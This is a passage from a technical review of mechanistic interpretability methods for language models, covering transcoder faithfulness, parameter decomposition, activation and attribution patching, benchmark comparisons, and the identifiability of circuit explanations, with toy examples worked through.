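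The researchers also ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of the ablation. This is encouraging, but part of the correlation follows from how the test is set up. The researchers freeze attention in the original model during the test, so removing the vector a feature adds is almost bound to change the next feature's input by the value of the edge. They acknowledge that they get direct effects "for free" and that the real test is whether the knock-on effects occur.

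The local replacement model matches the original less closely over several layers. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in both, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The differences then grew from layer to layer, especially in the size of the effects. They conclude that their circuits may be accurate only at a coarse level. In their case studies, they also usually changed whole groups of features at once, at whichever layers gave the largest effect.

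Goodfire, an interpretability company, compared the method with a circuit that other researchers had already found. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 Small should complete the date with a number above 11. In the known circuit, certain neurons promote years after the starting year and suppress earlier ones. The transcoder also had features that promote large numbers, but the most influential one did so largely regardless of the starting year, and could promote 62 after a starting year ending in 90. Goodfire suggests this may be because each feature was analysed in isolation. The features also came from the graph for a single prompt, so other features may compare the years when the starting year is different.

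### A feature that the model doesn't have

To find out whether a transcoder has learned the wrong mechanism, it helps to know the right one. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, uses a network that computes the absolute value of each of its inputs. Each output needs two neurons:

|xᵢ| = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ).

A transcoder trained on random inputs learns almost exactly these neurons. Olah then made 5 percent of the training data copies of a single point, p, with a 1 in the first three positions and 0 everywhere else. The transcoder learned a new feature that was active on p and output p, so it had memorised a point that the original network did not treat specially.

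The memorisation feature forms because of the sparsity penalty. The original network's mechanism needs three active features for p, one for each 1. The memorisation feature handles p by itself, and the features for the three positions shift so that they are inactive on p. Such a feature needs both repeated data and pressure for sparsity, and Olah found that the product of the two determines whether it forms.

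Suppose the memorisation feature's activity is ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2). On p this is 1, so the output is correct and the error is zero. If x₁ rises to 1.1, the original network's first three outputs become 1.1, 1 and 1, but the transcoder's become 1.1, 1.1 and 1.1. Each of these transcoder outputs depends on all three inputs, when it should depend on only one.

Olah's remedy uses the Jacobian, the table of slopes of every output with respect to every input. At p, the original network has slopes of 1 on the diagonal of the block for the first three positions and 0 elsewhere in it, while the memorisation feature has a 1 in all nine places. Adding the squared difference between the two Jacobians to the training objective would make the transcoder respond correctly to small changes as well as reproduce the output. Computing whole Jacobians is expensive, but one can compare their effects on random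 vectors instead, because

average of ‖J(MLP)·v − J(transcoder)·v‖²

is proportional to the full difference. In the toy network, this removed the memorisation feature, though some of the other features remained slightly distorted.

Olah presents these results as preliminary. Transcoders can match slopes by using features that are barely active, and a perfect match may not be desirable. If a network spreads each concept over many neurons that also help represent other concepts, its Jacobian will include small accidental slopes that an explanation should leave out.

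### Two steps turned into one

Cross-layer transcoders are meant to merge repeated work, which can also make them unfaithful to the original model. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", single-layer transcoders gave a chain of seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer transcoder merged into features in the first layer. This made the graph much easier to read. But Ameisen and colleagues also saw Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other along the way, and warn that merging them would be unfaithful if they also reinforce each other in the original model.

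In a one-week project, a group of researchers built a network by hand to test whether such merging can remove a real step. Its inputs a, b, c and d are each 1 or −1, and it computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), which is true if a differs from b and c differs from d. The first layer has four neurons:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1).

If a is 1 and b is −1, then e is 1. If a and b are equal, e and f are both 0. The second layer combines the results:

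i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1).

This is 1 when both pairs differ and 0 otherwise.

The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. It reconstructed both layers perfectly, but with a strong enough sparsity penalty, it replaced the two-step calculation with a lookup table. None of its second-layer features were ever active. Of the eight first-layer features it used, four each activated on one of the four inputs that make the answer true and wrote the answer directly to the second layer. The other four corrected the intermediate values when a pair was equal.

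One can write a simple table of this kind by hand. The feature

ReLU((a − b) + (c − d) − 3)

is 1 for the input (1, −1, 1, −1) and 0 for the other 15. Three more features, with the signs of the brackets changed, cover the other true cases, and i is the sum of all four. No error remains, so an attribution graph built from such features would have perfect replacement and completeness scores.

The original network and the lookup table respond differently to interventions. For the input (1, −1, 1, −1), e, g and i are all 1. Setting e to 0 in the original network makes i = ReLU(0 + 1 − 1) = 0. In the lookup table, i comes directly from the inputs, so it stays at 1.

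### Why the penalty rewards the shortcut

The two-step solution requires active features in both layers, while the shortcut uses only first-layer features, which have to be active anyway to reconstruct the first layer. Letting them also write to the second layer adds very little to the training penalty, and adds nothing if the penalty only counts active features.

Anthropic's penalty also depends on the size of the vectors a feature writes, but it measures them joined end to end as one long vector. If a feature writes vectors of length 1 to nine layers, the joined vector has length √9 = 3, whereas the lengths for nine separate features would add up to 9. The project's researchers propose adding up the lengths of each feature's vectors instead, which would remove the lower penalty for a single feature, or letting features write only to the next few layers. They hadn't tested either idea. A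 reader who had tried the first on Qwen 3 models replied that it made little difference to how active features were distributed across layers.

The project found signs of the same bias in real models. A cross-layer transcoder for GPT-2 Small often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while single-layer transcoders had similar numbers in every layer. In graphs for Gemma 2 2B that used a cross-layer transcoder, nearly all the contributions to the top logit came from the first two layers, whereas with single-layer transcoders they came about equally from all layers.

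The two methods also gave different explanations of one behaviour. Gemma can complete the MIT software licence's "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" with "sell". Single-layer transcoders revealed a group of features for present-tense verbs in lists. Suppressing these features changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling", and had a similar effect on a made-up licence. The cross-layer graph had no matching features and seemed to show pure memorisation.

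Nobody knows the true circuit in either language model, so this evidence is indirect. The project's researchers concede that Gemma may really use a lookup table here, in which case the intermediate step is an artifact of the single-layer transcoders. That is less likely because steering the verb features affected the original model. Zhuo and colleagues' transcoder for Qwen3-8B shows a milder version of the bias. It used the most features in the middle layers, which are the hardest to reconstruct, but it used more in the early layers than their difficulty would suggest and fewer than one per token in the last layer.

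### Is correct prediction enough?

The toy network prompted a discussion about what faithfulness means. One reader wanted to see inputs other than 1 and −1 tested, because they took faithfulness to be about giving the right output on new inputs. An author agreed that the test would be useful but thought faithfulness required more, since two programs might both multiply any pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school. The reader replied that unfaithfulness mattered only if it led to wrong predictions about new inputs.

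The handwritten lookup table agrees with the original network on the 16 training inputs and on every other input between −1 and 1, so testing more inputs in that range would not reveal a difference. Without any edits, the two differ only outside that range. With a = 2, b = −1 and c = d = 1, for example, the original network gives i = 1 and the table gives 0. Setting e to 0 reveals a difference even on an ordinary input. Faithfulness to the intermediate steps therefore matters in practice to anyone who plans to edit the model, even if they never use it on unusual inputs.

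The network in question uses two steps, and the transcoder was supposed to reveal them. A one-step circuit therefore isn't good enough, although a second reader objected that it might be, since a single layer could compute the whole function.

### Comparing transcoders with neurons

Olah's Jacobians have since become a way to test transcoders on real models. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 open-source transcoders for models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. In a late layer of Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder's Jacobian had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the real MLP's.

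Almost all of that similarity came from features that closely copied a single neuron. These features alone reached about 0.3, while the rest reached about 0.05. In late layers, the copies accounted for over half of all feature activity. They were also the most likely to reappear when the researchers retrained a transcoder from a different random start. In a transcoder with a million features, only 22,000 reappeared. That is close to the layer's neuron count, which is 20,480 if each neuron's positive and negative activity are counted separately.

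These results make it doubtful that the other features describe steps in the model's computation. Some of them respond to recognisable things that no single neuron represents, such as particular two-word phrases, but that doesn't show that the model uses those patterns in that form. Shabalin and Piotrowski measured only slopes, and didn't test whether transcoders respond correctly to larger interventions. Most of their evidence comes from single-layer transcoders. They also examined two small cross-layer transcoders, in which features that wrote more to later layers resembled neurons less. They regard this as a preliminary sign that the cross-layer connections are unfaithful.

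When training started from the neurons' own directions, the share of features whose reading direction resembled a neuron's rose from 11 to 92 percent, with little loss in reconstruction quality. But Shabalin and Piotrowski say it is still unclear whether the resulting features are faithful, so this can't yet be called a fix.

Transcoders do better against sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct a layer's activity from that same activity. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) tests both on a model whose true components are known. The transcoders' vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.709 with the true ones, compared with 0.465 for the autoencoder's. The paper suggests that having to reproduce what an MLP does, and not just its activity, rules out many convenient but wrong solutions, though evidently not all of them.

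### Splitting the weights instead

Parameter decomposition avoids training an imitation by splitting the model's own weights. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix as

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ.

Each term before Δ is a simple component that measures how much of the direction v is present in its input and writes a proportional amount of u. Δ is whatever is left over, like an error node, so the sum is exact by definition and can't show whether the components are the right ones.

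The method uses ablation to choose among the possible sums. For each input, a second network estimates which components are necessary, and training keeps their number small. Δ always counts as unnecessary. The model should then give nearly the same output when any combination of the unnecessary parts are removed, wholly or partly.

The phrase "any combination" is essential. Suppose a model multiplies its input by 3, and the only inputs are 1 and 2. A single component of 3 passes the test. We could instead split the weight into a component of 3 used only on input 1, another component of 3 used only on input 2, and a leftover of −3. These add up to 3, and on each input the designated component alone gives the right output. But if we remove only the leftover, the remaining weight is 6 and the output is twice what it should be.

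Bushnaq and colleagues describe the general version of this problem, in which a decomposition has a separate component for every training example. Like the lookup table for XOR, it reproduces every known output without describing how the model computes it. It can be built without looking inside the model. Requiring unnecessary components to be harmless in any combination rules out such a decomposition, because a component made for one example would interfere with the others.

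Checking every combination would take far too many runs, so the method tests random ones and searches for those that do the most damage. Bushnaq and colleagues applied it to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Of 38,912 components, about 10,000 remained in use, with an average of 205 necessary at each position in the text. The original model had a prediction loss of 2.71, where lower is better. Dropping only Δ raised the loss to 2.72, and keeping only the necessary components raised it to 2.94. The original model had reached 2.94 after about 12 percent of its training, so the necessary components still fail to capture a good deal of what it learned.

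The components also fail the ablation test if the search for damaging combinations is long enough, because some combinations of supposedly unnecessary components have a large effect on the output. After 20 steps of searching, the output differed from the original by 0.83 on a standard measure of the distance between probability distributions, and after 320 steps it differed by 40.2.

Bushnaq and colleagues want the decomposition to be more robust to ablations than this, but not completely robust, because a determined search can exploit small accidental effects in parts of the model that are otherwise idle. They haven't settled how much robustness is enough, but they suggest requiring the decomposition to hold under the ablations someone would realistically perform to understand or edit the model. They made one such edit themselves, changing what a single component writes to alter the model's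 predictions of emoticons.

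## Testing a decomposition by intervention

The XOR lookup table reproduced every output, but editing one neuron showed that the table described the wrong computation. In language models, the standard edit of this kind is activation patching, which copies part of a model's internal activity from a run on one prompt into a run on another.

### Copying one activation

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain the procedure with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome":

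1. Choose a second prompt that differs in one respect, such as "The Louvre is in".
2. Run the model on the Louvre prompt and save its activations.
3. Run it on the Colosseum prompt, but overwrite one component's output, such as that of an MLP, with the saved one. Let the later layers respond.
4. Record how much the output changes, for example in the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris".
5. Repeat this for other components.

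Suppose the logit difference is 6 on the Colosseum prompt and −5 on the Louvre prompt, and the patch lowers it from 6 to 2. The MLP's total effect is then 4. Direct logit attribution can split both the 6 and the −5 exactly, but the 2 comes from a third run that mixes the two prompts. If a later head had compensated for the patch, the result might have been 5, and the splits for the two original runs would have been the same.

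Patching is also more selective than deleting the MLP's output. That output may encode that the text is English or that the sentence is about a location, and deleting it would disrupt all of this. Patching changes only what differs between the prompts, so it can't find the components responsible for what they share. For example, patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" won't reveal the components that make the answer a country. Every result is therefore relative to the second prompt, which acts as a baseline.

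### Noising and denoising

The original prompt is usually called clean and the altered one corrupted. Noising copies a corrupted value into a clean run to test whether the clean value is necessary for the behaviour. Denoising copies a clean value into a corrupted run to test whether that value is sufficient to restore the behaviour.

Suppose a component C depends on A and B, which are both on in the clean run and off in the corrupted one. If C needs both (AND), noising either of them switches C off. Denoising just one does nothing, because the other is still off. If either is enough (OR), noising one does nothing and denoising one switches C on. Here are the effects on C, along with those for a plain sum and for the revenue example, with the new price and sales as the clean values:

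| C | Shapley value of each part | Effect of noising one part | Effect of denoising one part | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A AND B | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A OR B | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| A + B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Price × units | 5 | 6 | 4 | 2 |

The last column is the interaction. Noising A measures f₁₁ − f₀₁ and denoising it measures f₁₀ − f₀₀. Subtracting the second from the first gives Biewen's formula, so running both experiments recovers the interaction, which the Shapley values divide up and do not show separately. In a real model, this difference measures the interaction between one component and everything else that differs between the two runs.

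Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, used noising and denoising to sort the connections in a circuit, meaning the set of components and connections responsible for some behaviour. They labelled a connection AND if only noising found it, OR if only denoising found it, and ADDER if both did. They then checked the labels on the name-copying task in GPT-2 Small by removing one or two connections into the same component, 30 times for each receiving component. Removing two AND connections did about as much damage as removing one, and removing one OR connection did very little. Removing two ADDER connections did much more damage than removing one.

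The labels also match what researchers already knew about this circuit. Almost all OR connections into a component came from heads with the same function, as expected of backups, while AND connections usually came from heads with different functions. ADDER gates contributed the most to the output.

The gates describe how a component behaves on a pair of prompts, rather than a fixed property of its wiring. If A and B are off in the clean run and on in the corrupted one, an OR gate passes the test for AND, because noising either part switches C on and denoising only one leaves it on. Three labels are also too few, since noising and denoising both find the price and the units, which would therefore count as ADDER even though they interact. The sorting works only if the two searches are equally strict. If one returns far more connections than the other, some ADDER connections get the wrong label,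 so Chen and colleagues keep the two counts equal.

### Redundant parts

If either A or B is enough to keep C on, noising them one at a time gives each an effect of zero, although switching off both would switch off C. Many automated searches make this worse by deleting connections that seem unimportant as they go. A search that tests A first deletes it, because B still keeps C on, and then keeps B because it has become essential. If the search had started with B, it would have kept A instead. Chen and colleagues repeated several searches with different random seeds and found that the circuits varied less when the search used both noising and denoising. For circuits of 1,000 connections on the name-copying task, using both reduced the difference between one search method's circuits by about 90 connections.

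The circuits from the combined search also did better on a test of completeness, as removing them from the model did more damage. They were not noticeably more faithful, though. A circuit is faithful if it reproduces the model's behaviour when run alone, and one half of an OR gate is enough for that. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it hard to show that their circuits are superior.

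To measure redundant parts by noising, researchers have to change them together. There are too many possible groups to try them all, so they need a reason to test a particular one. Good reasons include a large effect in denoising with none in noising, and a shared function. Researchers can also test a whole circuit at once by noising everything outside it and checking that the behaviour survives. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) patch random subsets of the components that seem unimportant to estimate the chance that they have missed a large effect.

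### Estimating effects without running them

Even single patches can be too expensive. On a prompt of 1,024 tokens, DeepMind's Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position, and each would need its own run. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed, estimates all of them from two ordinary runs and one backward pass:

estimated effect = (corrupted value − clean value) × slope of the output at the clean value.

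This linear estimate assumes that the slope stays the same all the way to the corrupted value. Kramár and colleagues identify two ways it can miss an important component. An attention weight close to 1 may have a slope near zero but still fall steeply when the input changes a lot. A component's direct and indirect effects may also nearly cancel. If they are 10 and −9, the true total is 1, but overestimating the size of the indirect effect by 10 percent gives 10 − 9.9 = 0.1.

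The improved version, AtP\*, recalculates the attention weights exactly and uses slopes only for the rest of the computation. It also repeats the backward pass with one layer left out at a time, which removes cancellations that depend on that layer. The estimates determine which components to patch for real, and that patching removes false alarms.

In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) compared estimates from plain attribution patching with measured effects on 14 combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest effects, the average error was between 7 and 69 percent of the range of true effects. In GPT-2 Small, one head that detects repeated names ranked 7th by measured effect but 27th by attribution patching.

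They trace most of the error to the layers after the patched component. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the component, and the two were almost uncorrelated, so corrections based on the component alone don't help. Adding a term for the whole network's curvature reduced the error from 7.4 to 0.6 percent in one case. In another, the patch was too large for a single correction, and the same term raised the error from 22 to 47 percent, so they had to split the change into smaller steps.

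Relevance patching, or *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025), changes the slopes instead. It treats attention weights and normalisation scales as constants during the backward pass, simplifies the activation functions, and halves the slope at multiplications, as GIM does. On 100 pairs of name-copying prompts, its estimates for MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large had a correlation of 0.956 with the effects measured by activation patching, compared with 0.006 for attribution patching. The gains were smaller for attention outputs.

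### Does completeness help?

RelP's rules are partly meant to make the scores add up. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, prove that the scores do add up when each is measured from zero. The proof relies on the halving, because some MLPs multiply two functions of the same input. If a component with value 3 feeds both factors, removing it lowers the product from 9 to 0, but slope times value gives 6 × 3 = 18, which halving corrects to 9.

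When different components feed the two factors, halving the scores can give the wrong effect for each component. Suppose the price rises from 2 to 3 and unit sales rise from 4 to 6, so revenue rises by 10, from 8 to 18. At the new values, the slope of revenue is 6 for the price and 3 for the units. Multiplying these slopes by the changes of 1 and 2 gives scores of 6 and 6, which are exactly the effects of undoing each change alone. Halving gives 3 and 3, which don't match those effects or add up to the total rise of 10. With a zero baseline, the halved scores are 9 and 9, which add up to the revenue of 18, but setting either factor to zero would remove all 18.

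The general reason is that scores with completeness add up to the total change, but the measured effects of single patches often don't when parts interact, so the scores can't match them. Completeness is still useful for a single component. If integrated gradients follows one component from its clean to its corrupted value while the later layers respond, the slopes along that path add up to the component's own measured effect. The method therefore approximates the experiment well, but the effects of different components still needn't add up to the total change.

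Zhang and Wang ran integrated gradients in this way, one head at a time, on nine combinations of model and task, and the error was smaller than attribution patching's on all nine. For name-copying in GPT-2 Small, it was 3 percent, compared with 18 percent for attribution patching, but for factual recall in a small Pythia model it was still 64 percent, compared with 69. Coarse steps can't be the whole explanation for the remaining error. More steps should remove it, but for name-copying in the same Pythia model it was 17 percent with 10 steps and about 19 percent with roughly four times as many.

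RelP's high correlations don't settle the question either, because RelP changes several rules at once. The improvement may come from ignoring misleading slopes and have little to do with the sum. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found that circuits chosen by RelP were about as faithful as those chosen by integrated gradients, which needed ten times as many backward passes. Arora and colleagues got better circuits with RelP in almost every comparison on subject–verb agreement, where about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce nearly all of Llama 3.1 8B's behaviour.

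### Results on a shared benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, or MIB, allows a broader comparison. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, score a circuit by noising everything outside it and calculating

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(model) − m(nothing)).

Here m is the logit difference, and "nothing" means that every component has its corrupted value. If the logit difference is 6 on the Colosseum prompt and −5 on the Louvre prompt, a circuit that gives 4 has a faithfulness of 9/11, or 0.82. The benchmark computes faithfulness for circuits of many sizes and averages its distance from 1, so the best score is 0.

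In 2025 MIB was the basis of a competition, which Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report on. Three teams entered eight methods. One team's hybrid method averaged four existing ways of scoring connections. The scores below show how it compares with Mueller and colleagues' baselines:

| Method | Names, GPT-2 Small | Names, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 0.5B |
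|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Patching each connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Integrated gradients on inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Integrated gradients on activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Hybrid of four methods | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

Real patching does surprisingly badly on Qwen. Mueller and colleagues suggest they may have run it on too few examples because it is slow. They also point out that patching changes one connection at a time, while the benchmark changes many at once, and the effects of single changes don't reliably predict their joint effect. A poor result in this row therefore doesn't mean the measured effects are wrong.

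Another entry discarded connections whose estimated effect changed sign between samples of the data. It scored 0.01 or 0.02 on the names task in these two models, but 0.45 on multiple-choice questions in Llama 3.1, where attribution patching scored 0.09. No method in the competition was best for every task and model.

In 2026 Arora and colleagues added RelP. It scored an average of 0.08 over five tasks in Llama 3.1, the same as plain attribution patching, while the two versions of integrated gradients scored 0.10 and 0.16. Arora and colleagues also note that these versions are not guaranteed to keep the properties of the original method. The version on inputs, for example, averages the slopes and then multiplies by a component's total change, so the sum is no longer exact if the component changes unevenly along the path. An older variant called conductance avoids this problem, but recent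 benchmarks don't use it.

There is no good evidence that completeness makes a method track measured effects better. Integrated gradients often beats a single slope, but it also samples more of the model's behaviour, which is enough to explain the advantage. On Llama, the method proven to be complete only ties with the crudest estimate.

### What to put in place of the old value

Experiments on models have choices of their own. A component needs some replacement value, and there are four common kinds:

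- **Zero ablation** uses zero.
- **Mean ablation** uses the component's average over a dataset.
- **Resampling** uses its value on another prompt, as activation patching does.
- **Optimal ablation** uses a constant that training has chosen to do as little damage as possible.

Suppose a head adds 10 to a logit on every prompt. Zero ablation lowers the logit by 10, but resampling and mean ablation leave it unchanged. Both results are right, because the head contributes to the logit but doesn't explain why the model answers one prompt differently from another. As with baselines for input features, researchers should choose the replacement value that suits their question and report it.

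The choice of replacement values has a large effect on results. On the name-copying task in GPT-2 Small, attribution patching scored 0.03 on MIB with values from corrupted prompts, 0.29 with mean values and 0.30 with optimal ones. Mueller and colleagues expected corrupted values to do best because the benchmark also uses them to test the circuits.

A more basic objection is that an intervention can push the network into a state that never occurs in normal use, where its response reveals little about how it normally works. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, comes with a warning that zero ablation does this by construction. Substituting values from real prompts is safer, but can still produce a combination that is new to the network. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that a clean value may be incompatible with the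 corrupted run around it.

Interventions deliberately break up normal combinations of components, because if two components always vary together, nobody can tell which one matters without separating them. But later layers may not respond to the new combination as they usually would. Using prompts that differ as little as possible makes strange combinations less likely. Patching unrelated activity as a control also helps, because if that disrupts the output just as much, the original result probably came from the disruption itself.

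### What to measure

The result also depends on the measure of success. The same addition to a logit can change the probability a lot in one run and hardly at all in another, depending on the starting point. Accuracy is worse because it changes only when a component tips the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference, but a patch can raise it just by breaking the model. If the corrupted run gives the wrong answer, "Paris", a logit 5 higher than the right answer, and the patch makes the two logits equal, the score rises from −5 to 0. When the clean run scores 6, this looks like a 45 percent recovery. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the individual logits and comparing several measures.

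Faithfulness has a similar weakness. Suppose some components add 12 to the logit difference, others subtract 6, and nothing else contributes, so the model's total is 6. A circuit with half of the helpful contribution and none of the harmful contribution also gives 6, so its score is perfect. Heimersheim and Nanda consider these harmful components an unsolved problem. MIB therefore has a second score, which averages faithfulness itself and is higher for circuits that promote the right answer more strongly. The hybrid method's 2.43 on the name-copying task in GPT-2 Small was the competition's best result on this score. But a score above 1 means the circuits favour the right answer more strongly than the model does, so they can't describe it accurately.

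### What a successful patch establishes

Heimersheim and Nanda describe an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by promoting "Prize". If the corrupted prompts consist of random words, denoising the neuron alone restores the answer, but denoising the head alone doesn't, because the neuron also needs "Peace". The neuron's clean value already contains the result of the earlier steps, so someone who ran only this experiment might wrongly conclude that the neuron computes the answer by itself. Noising identifies the neuron, the head and both words as parts of the circuit.

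The experiment shows that changing the neuron's value changes the answer on these prompts, with these replacements and by this measure. The neuron is therefore causally relevant, which an exact sum can't establish. The experiment doesn't show what the neuron computes, whether other components are also involved, or whether the neuron matters on other prompts. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) similarly notes that benchmarks such as MIB test whether a method finds the right components but not whether anyone can explain what they do.

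An ordinary patch also doesn't show how an effect reaches the output. Component A might affect the output only through a later component B, or it might also act directly while B amplifies its signal. Patching A changes the output in both cases. Path patching distinguishes them by sending A's new value only to one chosen later component, or only to the output. If the output changes even when B still receives the old value, A must have an effect that doesn't pass through B.

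## Ruling out other mechanisms that fit the same sum

Path patching can show which route an effect takes through a network, but not what each part of the route computes. Two explanations of a network may assign different computations to the same parts and still fit every experiment anyone has run. A question is identifiable if the relevant evidence can single out one answer. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether interpretability questions are identifiable and found that many answers meet the usual criteria.

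### Many explanations for a small network

Researchers trained networks on simple logical functions such as XOR, keeping them small enough to list every candidate explanation. They then tried two common strategies. The first is to find a circuit that reproduces the output and then work out what its parts compute. For XOR, 85 circuits reproduced the output perfectly, with about 536 possible interpretations each, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations. The second is to start with an algorithm and look for internal states that behave like its variables. With two candidate algorithms, they found 159 ways to match variables to states.

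*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses an even simpler network to show how different circuits can produce the same output. The input X is 0 or 1, two parts A and B each copy it, and the output is A OR B. Because A and B are always equal, a circuit with either one alone reproduces the output. Preferring smaller circuits doesn't help, because it rules out the correct circuit, which contains both parts, and leaves A and B tied.

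An experiment can rule out some of the circuits that fit the same sum. If we set A to 1 while X is 0, the network outputs 1, but the circuit with only B predicts 0. Setting B to 1 rules out the circuit with only A in the same way, which leaves the circuit with both. Further experiments can only shorten the list of explanations that fit every result exactly. In a large network, though, nobody knows in advance which experiments will separate the candidates, so the paper recommends reporting all the surviving explanations instead of picking one.

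### Could they all be right?

One reply is that a network can have several correct descriptions. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that biologists study cells, organs and whole organisms without asking which level is the real one. A neuron's firing can be one step in an explanation of a brain circuit, and can itself be explained by the opening and closing of ion channels. They doubt that a neural network has one true decomposition, and would judge each by how well it helps people understand, predict and change the network.

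That is a good reason not to worry when one explanation is a more detailed version of another. But some rivals are on the same level. XOR can be computed as

(a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b),

or as

(a AND NOT b) OR (b AND NOT a).

When both inputs are 1, the intermediate values are both 1 in the first formula and both 0 in the second. If two researchers use these formulas to describe the same pair of neurons, at least one of them is wrong. Méloux and colleagues also fixed the behaviour and the criteria in advance, so differences in purpose can't account for all the explanations they found.

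### Checking the intermediate steps

Causal abstraction is a theory of what it means for a network to carry out a given algorithm. It requires a translation from the network's internal states to the algorithm's variables, and from interventions on the network to interventions on the algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, state the condition as

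τ(Run(network after i)) = Run(algorithm after ω(i)),

where τ translates states and ω translates an intervention i. Changing the network and then translating the result must give the same answer as translating the change and running the algorithm.

One of their examples is a task from psychology. Given two pairs of objects, one has to say whether the pairs are alike, in that both contain matching objects or neither does. A natural algorithm has three steps:

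1. Let B₁ be 1 if the first two objects match, and 0 otherwise.
2. Let B₂ be 1 if the last two objects match, and 0 otherwise.
3. Answer "yes" if B₁ equals B₂.

To test whether a network works this way, researchers use interchange interventions, which are activation patches for which the algorithm predicts the exact result. For example, the inputs AA BC and DE FF each have one pair that matches and one that doesn't, so the answer to both is "no". If researchers run the network on AA BC but replace the state that supposedly holds B₂ with its value from DE FF, both variables should be 1 and the network should answer "yes". A patch that merely carried over the second input's answer would give "no". Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such predictions that come true.

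Sometimes individual neurons represent a variable. In a network that Geiger and colleagues describe, one neuron computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and another computes ReLU(x₂ − x₁). They have the same value only when x₁ equals x₂, so together they represent B₁. In trained networks, each variable is usually spread over many neurons. In earlier work, Geiger and others found no set of neurons that fitted the algorithm in a network trained on this task. They did find a match after rotating a layer's coordinates, so that each new coordinate was a weighted sum of neurons.

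A method called distributed alignment search learns the rotation. It converts a layer's activity to the new coordinates, swaps the values of some of them between two inputs, converts back and runs the rest of the network. Training adjusts the rotation to make the network's answers match the algorithm's predictions as often as possible.

### When every algorithm fits

The definition of causal abstraction doesn't limit the conversion to rotations. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under a few assumptions, any algorithm for a task fits any network that performs the task if any reversible conversion is allowed. The main assumptions are that each layer's activity still identifies the input, that some activity at each layer would produce each possible output, and that the network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the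 right order.

The assumptions suggest that this works because a layer's activity identifies the input. A complicated enough conversion can therefore recover the input, calculate the algorithm's variables in place of the network, and store them in its own coordinates. After a swap, it only has to convert the new combination of variables into some activity that makes the network give the required answer, and such activity exists.

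A perfect score gives no information about the network, because the conversion can produce that score just as a remainder makes an exact sum balance for every dataset. But a remainder takes one subtraction to compute, while a suitable conversion has to be learned, and learning can fail.

However, it often succeeds. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia language models on the name-copying task, using an algorithm with a single variable for the order in which the names appear, which determines the right name. With a flexible nonlinear conversion, the algorithm fitted a 410-million-parameter model with nearly perfect accuracy throughout training, even at the start, when the weights were random, although the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000. The algorithm also fitted two smaller models that never learned the task. With rotations, accuracy was nearly perfect only in the fully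 trained model.

Allowing flexible conversions also removed evidence about where a network holds the variables. On the matching task, rotations fitted the three-step algorithm much less well in the third layer than in earlier ones, which suggests that the separate comparisons are harder to recover there. With nonlinear conversions, the fit was nearly perfect in all three layers.

Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised a version of this problem decades ago. They argued that if running a program only means that some mapping exists between physical states and the program's states, far too many objects run far too many programs. Philosophers responded by requiring the causal relations to match too. Geiger and colleagues regard the new theorem as an even stronger version of the old argument, because it holds even when the causal relations match.

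They nevertheless accept the permissive definition as a minimal notion of implementation, but require more of an explanation. In one of their examples, a circuit computes whether the first pair matches (D₁) and separately computes the final answer (D₂) directly from all four objects. Its output copies D₂ and ignores D₁. No part of the circuit holds B₂, but one can calculate B₂ by checking whether D₁ equals D₂. With this relabelling, the circuit counts as running the three-step algorithm, although "setting B₁" now means replacing the rule that computes D₂ as well as fixing D₁. The relabelled circuit gives the correct result for every what-if question about the algorithm, but few people would say that it solves the task in those three steps.

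### Linear conversions can fail too

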